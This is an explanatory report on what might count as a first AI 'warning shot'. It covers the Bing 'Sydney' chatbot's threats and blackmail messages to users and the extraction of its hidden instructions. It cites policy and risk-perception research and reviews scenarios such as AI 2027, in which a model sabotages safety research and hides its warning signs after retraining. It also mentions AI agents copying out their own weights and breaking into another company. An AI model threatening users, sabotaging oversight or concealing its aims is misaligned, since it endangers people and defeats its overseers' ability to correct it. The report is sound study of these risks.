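# Candidate first AI warning shots: types of event and how strongly each would be noticed

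## What counts as a warning shot

In writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event that reveals a larger danger and raises concern about it while a response is still possible. The larger danger is usually an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Researchers, scenario writers and AI companies expect that smaller shocks may come first. Their many proposed candidates include a forged video just before an election, a market crash, a blackout, and an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's computers. They disagree about which of these would count as warning shots, and have already disagreed about a real case from 2023.

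### The Sydney case

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, got the chatbot to output its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its confidential instructions, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked it what it knew about him. TIME's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) recounts that the reply listed his personal details and described him as "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded messages threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin him, which vanished from the chat moments later. The chatbot also repeatedly told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that it loved him. GeekWire reported that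 he lost a night's sleep over the exchange.

None of this was new, but hardly anyone had noticed it when it first appeared. The blogger Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a complaint about the same arguing and gaslighting that a user in India had posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported in Fortune that the chatbot had rattled users months before the launch.

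Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot". He argued that a system with internet access had threatened its users and failed in ways nobody understood, and that more capable systems of the same kind were coming. The essay *Bing's threats are a warning shot* (2023) agreed, arguing that the threats were more than a bug because a leading technology firm had released a powerful tool without knowing how it would respond.

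Microsoft described a much smaller problem. *The new Bing & Edge*, its post on the first week of testing, reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. It explained that sessions of fifteen or more questions could "confuse the model" or lead it to copy the user's tone, and that most users would never see this. A newsletter item, *Bing Unbound*, described the episode as "wacky behavior". Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns and set the chatbot to end any exchange about its feelings.

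Nobody disputed the transcripts. Sydney hurt no one, and von Hagen himself told TIME that he did not feel at risk, because the tool could do so little. Leahy and Microsoft disagreed about what the failure meant for later systems. Leahy expected it to get worse as systems became more capable, whereas Microsoft treated it as a fault of long conversations that a limit on length would remove.

### Competing definitions

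The strictest definition comes from the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its reference entry *Warning shot* defines the term as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes". Sydney falls far short of that, as would nearly everything anyone has proposed as a first AI shock. The entry uses *warning sign* for any event that increases concern about a category of existential risk, even the publication of a very persuasive book, and notes that people sometimes use "warning shot" in this wider sense.

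AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, defines the term more loosely, as an event that AI causes and that greatly increases concern about existential risk from AI. It traces the phrase in AI safety writing to the researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubted that people would muster a response to failing AI systems "until we have a clear warning shot". He added that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, the medium-sized ones may never come. If so, a quick repair like Microsoft's may prevent a later failure that would have persuaded more people.

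A *fire alarm* differs from a warning shot, though writers often confuse the two. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, but the bell creates common knowledge because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

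Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In a passage reprinted in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he warned that people who wait for one will, at best, act too late to help much. A fire alarm in this sense need not harm anyone. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided that people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems have passed several milestones that people once proposed, including chess and Go, but no such agreement formed around any of them. The EA Forum entry defines the term slightly differently, as a signal that makes it common knowledge that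 AGI is an existential risk, rather than a signal that AGI is near. For comparing shocks, the danger matters more than when AGI arrives, so from here on this report uses *fire alarm* for an event that makes a danger common knowledge and action on it no longer embarrassing.

Two further definitions set a numerical threshold. The EA Forum entry cites a question about plausible warning-shot scenarios, posted in March 2020 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later became known for his AI forecasts. He asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. One reply objected that the threshold was high and that COVID-19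 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics. Another said that a really good book might meet it.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2024) sets a still stricter test, defining a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. In the discussion under the post, Charbel-Raphaël cited a forecasting study from Philip Tetlock in which AI sceptics estimated how they would react to escalating incidents. They expected that even incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the chance of doom only from 0.10% to 0.25%. If that forecast is roughly right, there may be no event that meets the 2024 test.

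### The event and the reaction

These definitions mix the event with people's reaction to it. The 2020 and 2024 tests are based almost entirely on the reaction, so a book can pass and a pandemic can fail. The essay *Preparing for a Warning Shot* describes only the event, "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. The EA Forum's definition includes both the event and the reaction, so an observer could apply it only years afterwards, once it was clear whether the risk had fallen.

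Defining a warning shot by both the event and the reaction to it leaves no word for a disaster that people ignore. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million and notes that societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. The essay therefore separates the question of whether an event will occur from whether it will lead to effective action. This is better for comparing events, because one can describe a blackout or an escaped AI system in advance but has to predict the reaction.

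The definition at the head of this section mostly follows that approach. The event must raise concern, but it need not persuade a set number of people or lead to a law or treaty. A *candidate event* is a kind of incident that someone has proposed as a possible first warning shot, whether or not it has happened and whatever follows. (Political scientists use a related term, *focusing event*, for a sudden harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time.) Sydney was a candidate. It also raised some concern in time to matter, since the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation when he urged the US Senate to regulate AI that July. Leahy and Microsoft disagreed about whether it *revealed a larger danger*.

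### Gwern's objection

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a 2024 comment on the response to Sydney, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a definition cannot settle such a disagreement, because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug with an easy patch. Gwern attributes the latter view to Mikhail Parakhin, then the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing. So someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has not committed to worrying after any particular event, because they will decide for themselves what counts as one.

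The objection is also psychological. Early failures will look amateurish, even adorable, much as a small child's threat to kill you is funny. Adults laugh because children almost always grow up into moral adults, and parents who have reason to doubt this about their own child don't find such threats funny. Nothing comparable guarantees how AI systems will develop. People also relax with each harmless failure. Sydney, for example, became a source of memes. Gwern compares this to the normalisation of deviance that precedes many industrial accidents, in which a fault recurs without harm and everyone gets used to it.

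The charge of circularity succeeds completely against the 2020 and 2024 tests, but it is much weaker against the idea of a candidate event. Sceptics and believers can check a description such as "an AI system copies itself to an outside server without instructions" in the same way, without first being persuaded of anything.

The claim that an event reveals a larger danger is an inference, as Gwern says, but people can test it by checking whether a repair removed the cause or only the symptom, and whether the behaviour returns in later systems. Gwern reports that Sydney-like personas appeared in several later models, including an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. But Gwern also says those models had probably learned the persona from web pages about Sydney, which weakens the evidence. A recurrence in a model not trained on text about Sydney would be stronger evidence.

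No definition can make people recognise a warning shot when it happens. As a partial remedy, *Preparing for a Warning Shot* suggests deciding in advance how to respond to which events, before panic and self-interest distort judgement. That would at least make it visible if people changed their criteria afterwards.

### Near-misses, disasters and demonstrations

Gwern defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happens. Soldiers at a checkpoint fire warning shots at an approaching car, but if it drives on and they kill the people inside, that would be reported as a shooting, not a warning shot. The EA Forum entry uses the term only for global catastrophes. No event fits both definitions if they are read literally. A footnote on AISafety.info distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one. An AI that tries to break out of its safeguards and is caught before it does harm is a warning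 shot only in the broad sense.

A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI system that its developer catches copying out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weakness of near-misses is that the harm stays hypothetical, so people can disagree about what they show. Gwern points to the Cold War, when commanders more than once came close to ordering nuclear attacks. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, others that the system worked. The most informative near-misses may also be rare, if a capable system with hostile aims would hide those aims until it could succeed.

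A *limited disaster* causes real harm, but far less than the danger it points to. AISafety.info's example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which changed how Americans saw nuclear power, "for better or worse". Victims or wreckage leave no doubt that something happened, but people can still disagree about what caused it and what to do next, as they did over COVID-19.

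A *staged demonstration* is an event arranged to show the danger, for instance by letting officials watch an AI tool guide a novice through steps towards a biological weapon. Of the three types, it is the closest to a literal warning shot, which is deliberately fired to miss. It can come early, and the organisers can ask the audience in advance which result would change its mind. But the audience knows that the organisers wanted the result. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* records the complaint that AI laboratories already exaggerate signs of misalignment, and concedes that researchers who think the risk is very high may have a motive to do so, because they want to encourage precaution. Ordinary safety tests fall somewhere between a demonstration and a near-miss, and researchers disagree about whether a deceptive model found in a laboratory should count as a warning shot at all.

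### Misuse and rogue agents

*Misuse* means that a person uses AI on purpose to do harm. A *rogue agent* is an AI system that takes consequential actions no responsible person asked for or allowed. The difference is who wanted the outcome, however much of the work the AI did. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent carried out most of the steps on its own, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. That was misuse because people had given the agent the task. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of *Preparing for a Warning Shot* commented that this seemed to be what the essay had described.

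Sydney fits neither term. Nobody at Microsoft wanted its threats, but threats on a screen are not consequential actions, and the company suggested that users had provoked them. Gwern expected people to use this defence again when a behaviour takes elaborate prompting to bring out. Plain accidents, in which a system does its assigned job badly, also fit neither term. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Misuse raises questions about who has access to a system and what safeguards limit them, while a rogue agent raises the question of whether its developers can control it at all.

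### The events compared

The proposed first shocks fall into seven types. The first six are mainly *acute harms*, which happen in one short, datable event, and the last is a *diffuse harm*, which spreads over many people and a long time. The list omits some events from the appendix to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* that would alarm people without directly harming anyone, such as mass whistleblowing by lab staff.

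- Deepfakes and election crises: someone uses AI-made audio, images or video to deceive voters or set off a political emergency.
- Market crashes linked to AI: prices collapse because automated trading goes wrong or because investors lose faith in AI companies.
- Cyberattacks carried out with AI: criminals or states use AI to break into computer systems, at worst those that run power, water or fuel supplies.
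- AI agents that act without permission, and accidents at AI developers: a system oversteps its limits, attacks an outsider, or fails inside the company that built it.
- Biological near-misses: someone gets AI help towards making a dangerous pathogen, and the attempt fails or the authorities stop it before an outbreak.
- Military incidents involving AI: an AI-enabled weapon or command system kills the wrong people or pushes states towards war.
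- Job losses and other harms without a single moment: the damage builds up over years, and no one can name the day it happened.

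## What makes an event noticed, blamed on AI and acted on

The seven types of event differ in how many people would hear of them, whether those people would blame AI, and whether anyone would act on them. Political scientists and psychologists asked the same questions about oil spills, earthquakes and reactor accidents decades ago. Their research explains fairly well why some shocks dominate the news, but much less well why only some of those shocks lead to new laws.

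### How a window for action opens

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the most widely used account of how an issue reaches lawmakers. He described policymaking as three streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and solutions from people inside and outside government. The political stream contains conditions that affect what gets attention, such as the national mood. The streams run mostly independently, so a civil servant may polish a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem it would solve.

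Occasionally the streams meet, so that officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists and the politics favour it. Kingdon called this a *policy window*. *Policy entrepreneurs*, his term for people who put a lot of their own time, energy and money into a cause, try to use it to attach their preferred solution to the problem of the day. They have to act quickly because windows stay open only briefly, according to the college textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

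If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, a senator with a draft bill to license AI developers could present the shutdown as proof that the country needed the bill, and a security company could present it as proof that hospitals needed better software. The security company would find it easier to persuade people if the government had just won an election by promising to deregulate.

Kingdon thought that a window could open because of a change in an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, or because of a *focusing event*. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper he marked as work in progress, Birkland (2019) notes that Kingdon's focusing events included disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and the personal experiences of policymakers. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

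Kingdon also thought that an event seldom changes the agenda without an "accompaniment", such as a vague worry people already have or a similar event around the same time. When he interviewed transport specialists over several years, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago that year and two aircraft had collided over San Diego in late 1978. A second crash can make people see a trend where they might have seen a fluke. If the same is true of AI incidents, the first may matter mainly because it makes people take the next one seriously.

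### Attention without policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who has tested the idea of focusing events most closely, limits it to disasters. He defines a *potential focusing event* as one that is sudden, rare and harmful (or suggests that greater harm is coming), affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will draw.

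The condition about learning at the same time is hard for AI incidents to meet. A developer that finds misbehaviour in its own logs may know about it for weeks before anyone else, and can publish its own account first. The condition about place favours events whose harm is concentrated in one location. Birkland repeats Kingdon's example that an airliner crash attracts far more notice than many scattered car accidents, although flying is statistically safer.

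Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the argument and others to contain it. Groups that want change have to act while the alarm lasts, but their opponents only need to delay until attention fades and people notice what the remedy would cost.

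New policy follows much less reliably. The best evidence is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, a study of 85 countries over eight years by Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues. They measured the severity of natural hazard events by deaths, economic losses and people affected. After controlling for differences such as income level, they found no general association between either the number or the severity of events and better policy on disaster risk. Daniel Nohrstedt added, in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), that neither a country's level of development nor the type of disaster made a difference.

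Nobody disputes that floods are dangerous or that floodwater caused the damage, and governments know many of the remedies, yet on average across 85 countries, more disasters did not bring more reform. This is a reason to doubt that a shock would settle the argument about AI. But an AI disaster, unlike a flood, would have a company behind it, and anger at a company can lead to regulation. The average also leaves room for the occasional event that changes a great deal.

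An event may lead to a law that has little to do with what the event revealed. On 11 September 2001, hijackers carried weapons past airport checkpoints and got through unlocked cockpit doors. Birkland expected the debate to narrow to screening and cockpit security. Both improved, but aviation specialists also revived many older ideas, from better bomb detectors to tighter controls on airport staff. The quickest major law, the USA Patriot Act, consisted largely of criminal justice measures that the political right had wanted for years. Congress passed it more than a year before the official commission on the attacks began work.

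The 1999 shooting at Columbine High School led to many more explanations than policies. People blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for security and violence prevention, which were among the few things it could easily legislate on. Birkland now doubts his earlier view that events make the causes of a problem clearer. He thinks a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits the policy it wants.

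Political division may make this worse. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* attributes the weakened effect of focusing events to the misinformation and polarisation around COVID-19. If that is right, an AI shock today would change policy less than a similar shock would have in 1979.

### Dread, the unknown and signal value

Birkland's conditions describe events, but people also react to the kind of danger involved. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers asked members of the public to rate many hazards on traits such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the results in *Perception of risk* (1987) and reported that the traits mostly grouped into two dimensions.

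- *Dread risk* is high when people feel dread and a lack of control, when the hazard could kill many people at once, and when those who bear the danger are not those who benefit.
- *Unknown risk* is high when people cannot observe the hazard, when it is new, when science understands it poorly, and when the harm appears only after a delay.

Handguns score high on dread but not on the unknown, while microwave ovens in the 1980s scored high on the unknown but not on dread. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Dread mattered more for politics, because the higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' judgements of risk instead tracked expected annual deaths, which is one reason specialists so often think the public worries about the wrong things.

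Slovic also argued that an accident has *signal value*, meaning the information it gives people about what may happen next. A train crash that kills many passengers may have little effect beyond the victims and their families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign of a larger danger to come.

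Sydney did no real harm and mattered almost entirely as a signal. Many AI failures should score high on the unknown, since even the systems' developers often cannot explain them. Dread varies much more. If a lorry's automatic brakes fail and a pedestrian dies, most people will see a road accident involving a new component. If an AI agent poisons a town's water and nobody can work out why, the event will score high on both dread and the unknown, even if the death toll is the same. The unknown score can also fall as people get used to AI, so the same failure may be a weaker signal in later years.

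### How a risk grows on its way to the public

Kasperson, Renn and six colleagues, including Slovic, combined these findings with research on institutions and the media in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They wanted to explain why a risk that experts consider minor sometimes causes a massive public reaction. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some parts of a signal, weakens others and passes the altered message on.

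An event starts the process by producing signals, either through direct experience or through reports. The signals reach "amplification stations", among them scientists, the organisation that manages the risk, public agencies, news media, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues. Each person who receives the information is also a station. Kasperson and colleagues proposed these steps as a hypothesis:

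1. People and institutions filter the signals, because they can handle only a fraction of them.
2. They decode the ones they keep, working out what the message means.
3. They draw inferences from the information, often by mental shortcuts.
4. They attach social values to it, which tell them what it implies for policy.
5. They talk it over with their peers, who help them to interpret it and decide whether it is valid.
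6. They form an intention to tolerate the risk or to act against it or against whoever manages it.
7. They act, alone or in groups, to accept, ignore, tolerate or change the risk.

People's responses then cause secondary effects, such as lost sales, protests, new regulation, higher insurance costs and lasting distrust. Some of these spread to other companies or technologies, and each can produce a new round of signals.

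The same process can make a risk seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which caused relatively little public concern in 1988 despite their well-documented harm. Filtering can also start before the public hears anything. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on food and groundwater, which people were already anxious about, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. The public therefore heard about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air. An AI company that reported an incident as a data breach, without mentioning what its agent was trying to do, would similarly affect everything that followed.

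The framework's weakness is that it covers nearly everything that can happen after an accident. If a large reaction counts as amplification and a small one as attenuation, no outcome can refute it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that only time would show whether a theory of this kind could predict specific public responses. The framework is useful as a checklist of what to examine, particularly who speaks first and what they leave out.

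### Three Mile Island

The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One reactor lost its coolant, part of its fuel melted, and some radioactive gas and iodine escaped. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), in which the AI research group AI Impacts compares past shocks, describes the harm as "too small to measure". Kasperson and colleagues thought the release was unlikely to kill anyone.

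They nevertheless considered it one of the most damaging accidents for society in US history. It devastated the company that owned the plant. They also blamed it for stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide, stronger public opposition and weaker prospects for nuclear power, and thought it may have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. On this account, nearly all of these effects came from what the accident signalled rather than from its direct harm.

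The timing weakens that account. Birkland cites the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, who found that the image of nuclear power had already changed from cheap and abundant to risky by the mid-1970s. They judged that civilian nuclear power in the US was effectively dead by 1974. AI Impacts adds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975 and that many planned plants had already lost their backing by the time of the accident. No company began building a new plant in the US for decades after the accident, but it isn't clear how many would have done so without it.

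The Three Mile Island accident probably sped up a decline in nuclear power that had already begun and made it harder to reverse, as Kingdon's idea that such events need an accompaniment would predict. By 1979 the industry already faced a sceptical regulator and organised opponents, and the accident strengthened their position. It therefore doesn't show that a harmless accident can stop an industry without years of earlier work.

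People also interpreted the Three Mile Island accident differently. It caused no visible damage, so the nuclear industry told Congress that its backup systems had worked. Birkland contrasts this with the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Oil companies couldn't make a similar claim because the public had seen pictures of oil-covered birds and beaches. They appeared before Congress less often than before, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided that one. A year after the spill, a new law began to phase in double hulls for tankers. An AI near-miss would resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez, because the developer could also present it as proof that its safeguards worked.

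### MIRI's criteria

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (MIRI, 2026) applies questions like these to AI and lists the criteria that MIRI's researchers think an event must meet to bring about an effective response. The table matches each criterion with the measures used to compare events.

| MIRI's criterion | What it requires | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on present understanding | Timing |
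| Timely | It happens before the chance of effective prevention has gone | Timing |
| Visceral | People notice it and it makes an impression on them | Visibility and emotional resonance |
| Sudden | It happens, or its effects arrive, within a short time, so that society experiences a single moment | Visibility |
| Unexpected | The audience had not predicted it and has to rethink | Emotional resonance |
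| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Attribution |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | The reaction, not the event |
| Response available | A legitimate policy is ready, with advocates in a good position to promote it | The political setting, not the event |

The last two criteria concern the response to an event rather than the event itself. MIRI does not grade the availability of a response because it is largely the same for every type of event. Backlash depends on which remedy people favour. A pandemic that someone started with AI help might increase support for AI in medicine, and an AI cyberattack might increase demand for AI defences.

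MIRI advocates an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, so it would consider a response to a shock a failure if it improved hospital security and disease monitoring but left AI companies free to continue. Someone who thinks that good defences can contain the danger would consider the same response a success. The researchers grade AI-caused pandemics, several military uses of AI and cyberattacks on essential services, and conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. Their pessimism comes partly from how much they want the response to achieve.

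The requirement that the event be unexpected seems to contradict Kingdon, who thought that events work by confirming what people already suspect. The two claims may apply to different audiences. Birkland says that focusing events surprise generalists, such as elected officials, ordinary reporters and the public, but specialists have usually anticipated them. Counterterrorism experts knew before 2001 that attackers might rush a cockpit. The most effective event may be one that shocks legislators but that specialists have prepared for, because the specialists can then supply the policy.

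### Must an event pass every test?

An event that has to meet several criteria can be unlikely to meet them all, even if it is more likely than not to meet each one. Suppose an event has happened, and early enough. Leaving aside whether a response is available, five of MIRI's criteria remain. The event must be visceral, sudden and unexpected, people must attribute it to AI, and it must cause backlash. MIRI gives no probabilities for these, but if each has a 60% chance of being met and the five are independent, the chance that the event meets all of them is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

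The five criteria are not independent, however. A sudden event is easier to notice, and an event that frightens people is more likely to turn them against its cause. Suppose half of all events are dramatic, with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, and half are dull, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60% per criterion, but the chance of meeting all five rises to about 30%, because dramatic events tend to meet them all. If the criteria were always met or missed together, it would be 60%.

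Some criteria can conflict. A catastrophe severe enough to convince everyone may leave governments too busy with the damage to act on AI. A cyberattack by a hostile state may frighten the whole country but direct its anger at that state. With enough conflicts of this kind, an event's chance of meeting all five criteria could fall to zero even if it had a 60% chance of meeting each one. The 8% figure is therefore only one possible value between 0% and 60%, and nobody has measured how the criteria vary together.

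There will also be more than one event. If each had an 8% chance of being noticed, blamed on AI and acted on, and they were independent, there would be a little over a 50% chance that at least one in ten events met all three conditions. In practice, a run of events that lead to no action may make people harder to surprise, though two shocks close together may have more effect than either alone.

The criteria are probably not all necessary, either. MIRI itself says that society might respond to something that was not sudden, though it thinks this is much harder. The ozone hole, which is on AI Impacts' list, fits poorly with the view that every criterion must be met. Scientists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and no one could see or feel the loss. Yet in 1987, two years after the hole was discovered, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase these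 chemicals out. They had also agreed the Vienna Convention in the year of the discovery, so a political process already existed. By contrast, the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory did not lead to significant changes in the rules on virus research. AI Impacts checked some of its cases only lightly. It also lists only events that campaigners used, so the list cannot show how often ignored events had the same features.

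Audiences can also respond differently to the same event. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while Japan shut its own down and later reopened some. A large advance in drone software might alarm defence officials but mean nothing to the public. The audience that matters is the one that can act, and for some remedies, such as a rule inside a single company, it may be very small.

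It makes sense to treat each criterion as raising or lowering an event's effect, so strength on one can partly make up for weakness on another. Attribution to AI is the hardest to do without, because people who do not connect an event with AI have no reason to change their minds about AI.

### Rating the events

Observers can judge some of this in advance, including whether a type of event would be sudden, whether its damage would show up in photographs, whether an AI system would leave traces that investigators could find, and whether anyone has already drafted a response. They can also reasonably estimate whether existing systems could cause such an event.

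Other factors become clear only after the event, including whom people blamed, whether they turned against AI or asked for more of it, and how long they kept paying attention. Timing is also partly unclear until afterwards, because nobody knows in advance when it will be too late to act. The scale below leaves timing out because it depends as much on the pace of AI development as on the event.

| | High | Medium | Low |
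|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Most adults in the country concerned hear of it within days, and it is major news abroad | It makes the general news, but mostly specialists follow it, or the public learns of it weeks late | Few people outside the field or organisation hear of it, or there is no particular day to report |
| Attribution | Most people who hear of it believe that AI caused it, and no other explanation has much support | People accept that AI played a part but disagree about how much, or blame a person, company or state at least as much | AI's part stays hidden or unproven, or most people blame something else |
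| Emotional resonance | Strangers feel fear, anger or grief, often because of identifiable victims or disturbing images | Those affected feel strongly, and others find it worrying but remote | Most people find it technical, abstract or funny |

A rating describes a plausible first case of each type, not the worst imaginable case. It is a forecast that people can check after a real event. Birkland suggests counting the bills legislators introduce, the witnesses who testify and the news stories, and tracking how related ideas spread on social media. In his own work he looked for an event's effects over the following two years, although he found that attention to some events faded much sooner.

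## How published AI scenarios stage their first shocks

Since 2021 a few researchers have published scenarios that describe, year by year or month by month, how advanced AI might arrive. The scenarios differ a good deal on when the first shock comes, who hears of it and what the government does next. One has no warning shot, another depends on a leaked memo, and a third depends on the deaths of four hospital patients.

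The most widely read AI scenarios come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked in 2020 what would count as a plausible warning shot, and from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He and his colleagues describe one period as plausibly as they can, assume it happened that way, and then write the next. Kokotajlo's reason is that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to entertain anyone or prove a point.

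### A future without a warning shot

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) covers 2022 to 2026 and appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. In the story, the AI systems of 2024 cannot deceive people cleverly, so there are no "obvious alignment warning shots or fire alarms". When a system pursues the wrong goal, the failure is crude enough that its developers fix it at once. In Kokotajlo's example, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot stalls, and the company writes a subtler reward.

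In 2025 researchers try to provoke something more alarming. They build tests in which an AI system could gain by treachery, and some systems press a "kill all humans" button or lie about how dangerous a proposed design is. The press covers this eagerly. But because people can also contrive tests in which the systems refuse to press the button or say that Islam is true, the public learns that an AI system will say almost anything in the right setting, and hardly anyone is shocked.

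Propaganda is the harm that does grow in the story. Political campaigns and foreign governments use AI to tailor it, and countries respond with patchy, badly enforced rules that may cover Facebook but not the New York Times, or advertisers but not campaigns. By 2026 most people stay within one of a few ideological territories online, and Western governments are too divided to act. This diffuse harm weakens the institutions that would have to respond to it.

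*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with him. Kokotajlo was right that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, and that researchers would set up tests of treachery and then argue about the confusing results. He tried his own control case on ChatGPT and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly got it to agree that Islam is true. On propaganda he conceded that he had "basically missed". The internet had not split into separate political systems, and AI propaganda seemed smaller than he had feared. But he also thought the effect might be as large as he had forecast without anyone realising, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so he could not say how much of this diffuse harm had happened.

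The essay also has nothing like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Kokotajlo foresaw the staged demonstrations better than the accident.

### A leaked memo

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows OpenBrain, an invented American company racing to automate AI research. They wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play through a crisis, and comments from more than 100 readers. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

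Several smaller shocks come before the famous one:

- In late 2026, as people fear for their jobs, 10,000 join an anti-AI protest in Washington. No policy follows from it.
- In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The company tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese rival. The authors describe no public reaction.
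- In July outside testers retrain a cheaper model on biological weapons data and find that it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. OpenBrain releases the model a week after the testers receive it.

So the first event to change policy is one that ordinary people don't appear to notice, and it speeds up the race.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 by September 2027 that is better at AI research than any human. The company's researchers find that some of Agent-4's safety work improves when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage that work. Tools for reading its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Any one of these findings could be a quirk, but the researchers put them together in a memo and ask the company to shelve the model until they understand it. The company's leaders hesitate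 because the evidence is circumstantial and their rival DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The public, already hostile to AI, is furious, and Chinese and Russian bots make it angrier. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers and says it has restored control. The committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. After light retraining, the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful.

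In the scenario's second ending, which branches off at the committee's decision, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The memo, the leak and the public anger are the same in both endings, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision.

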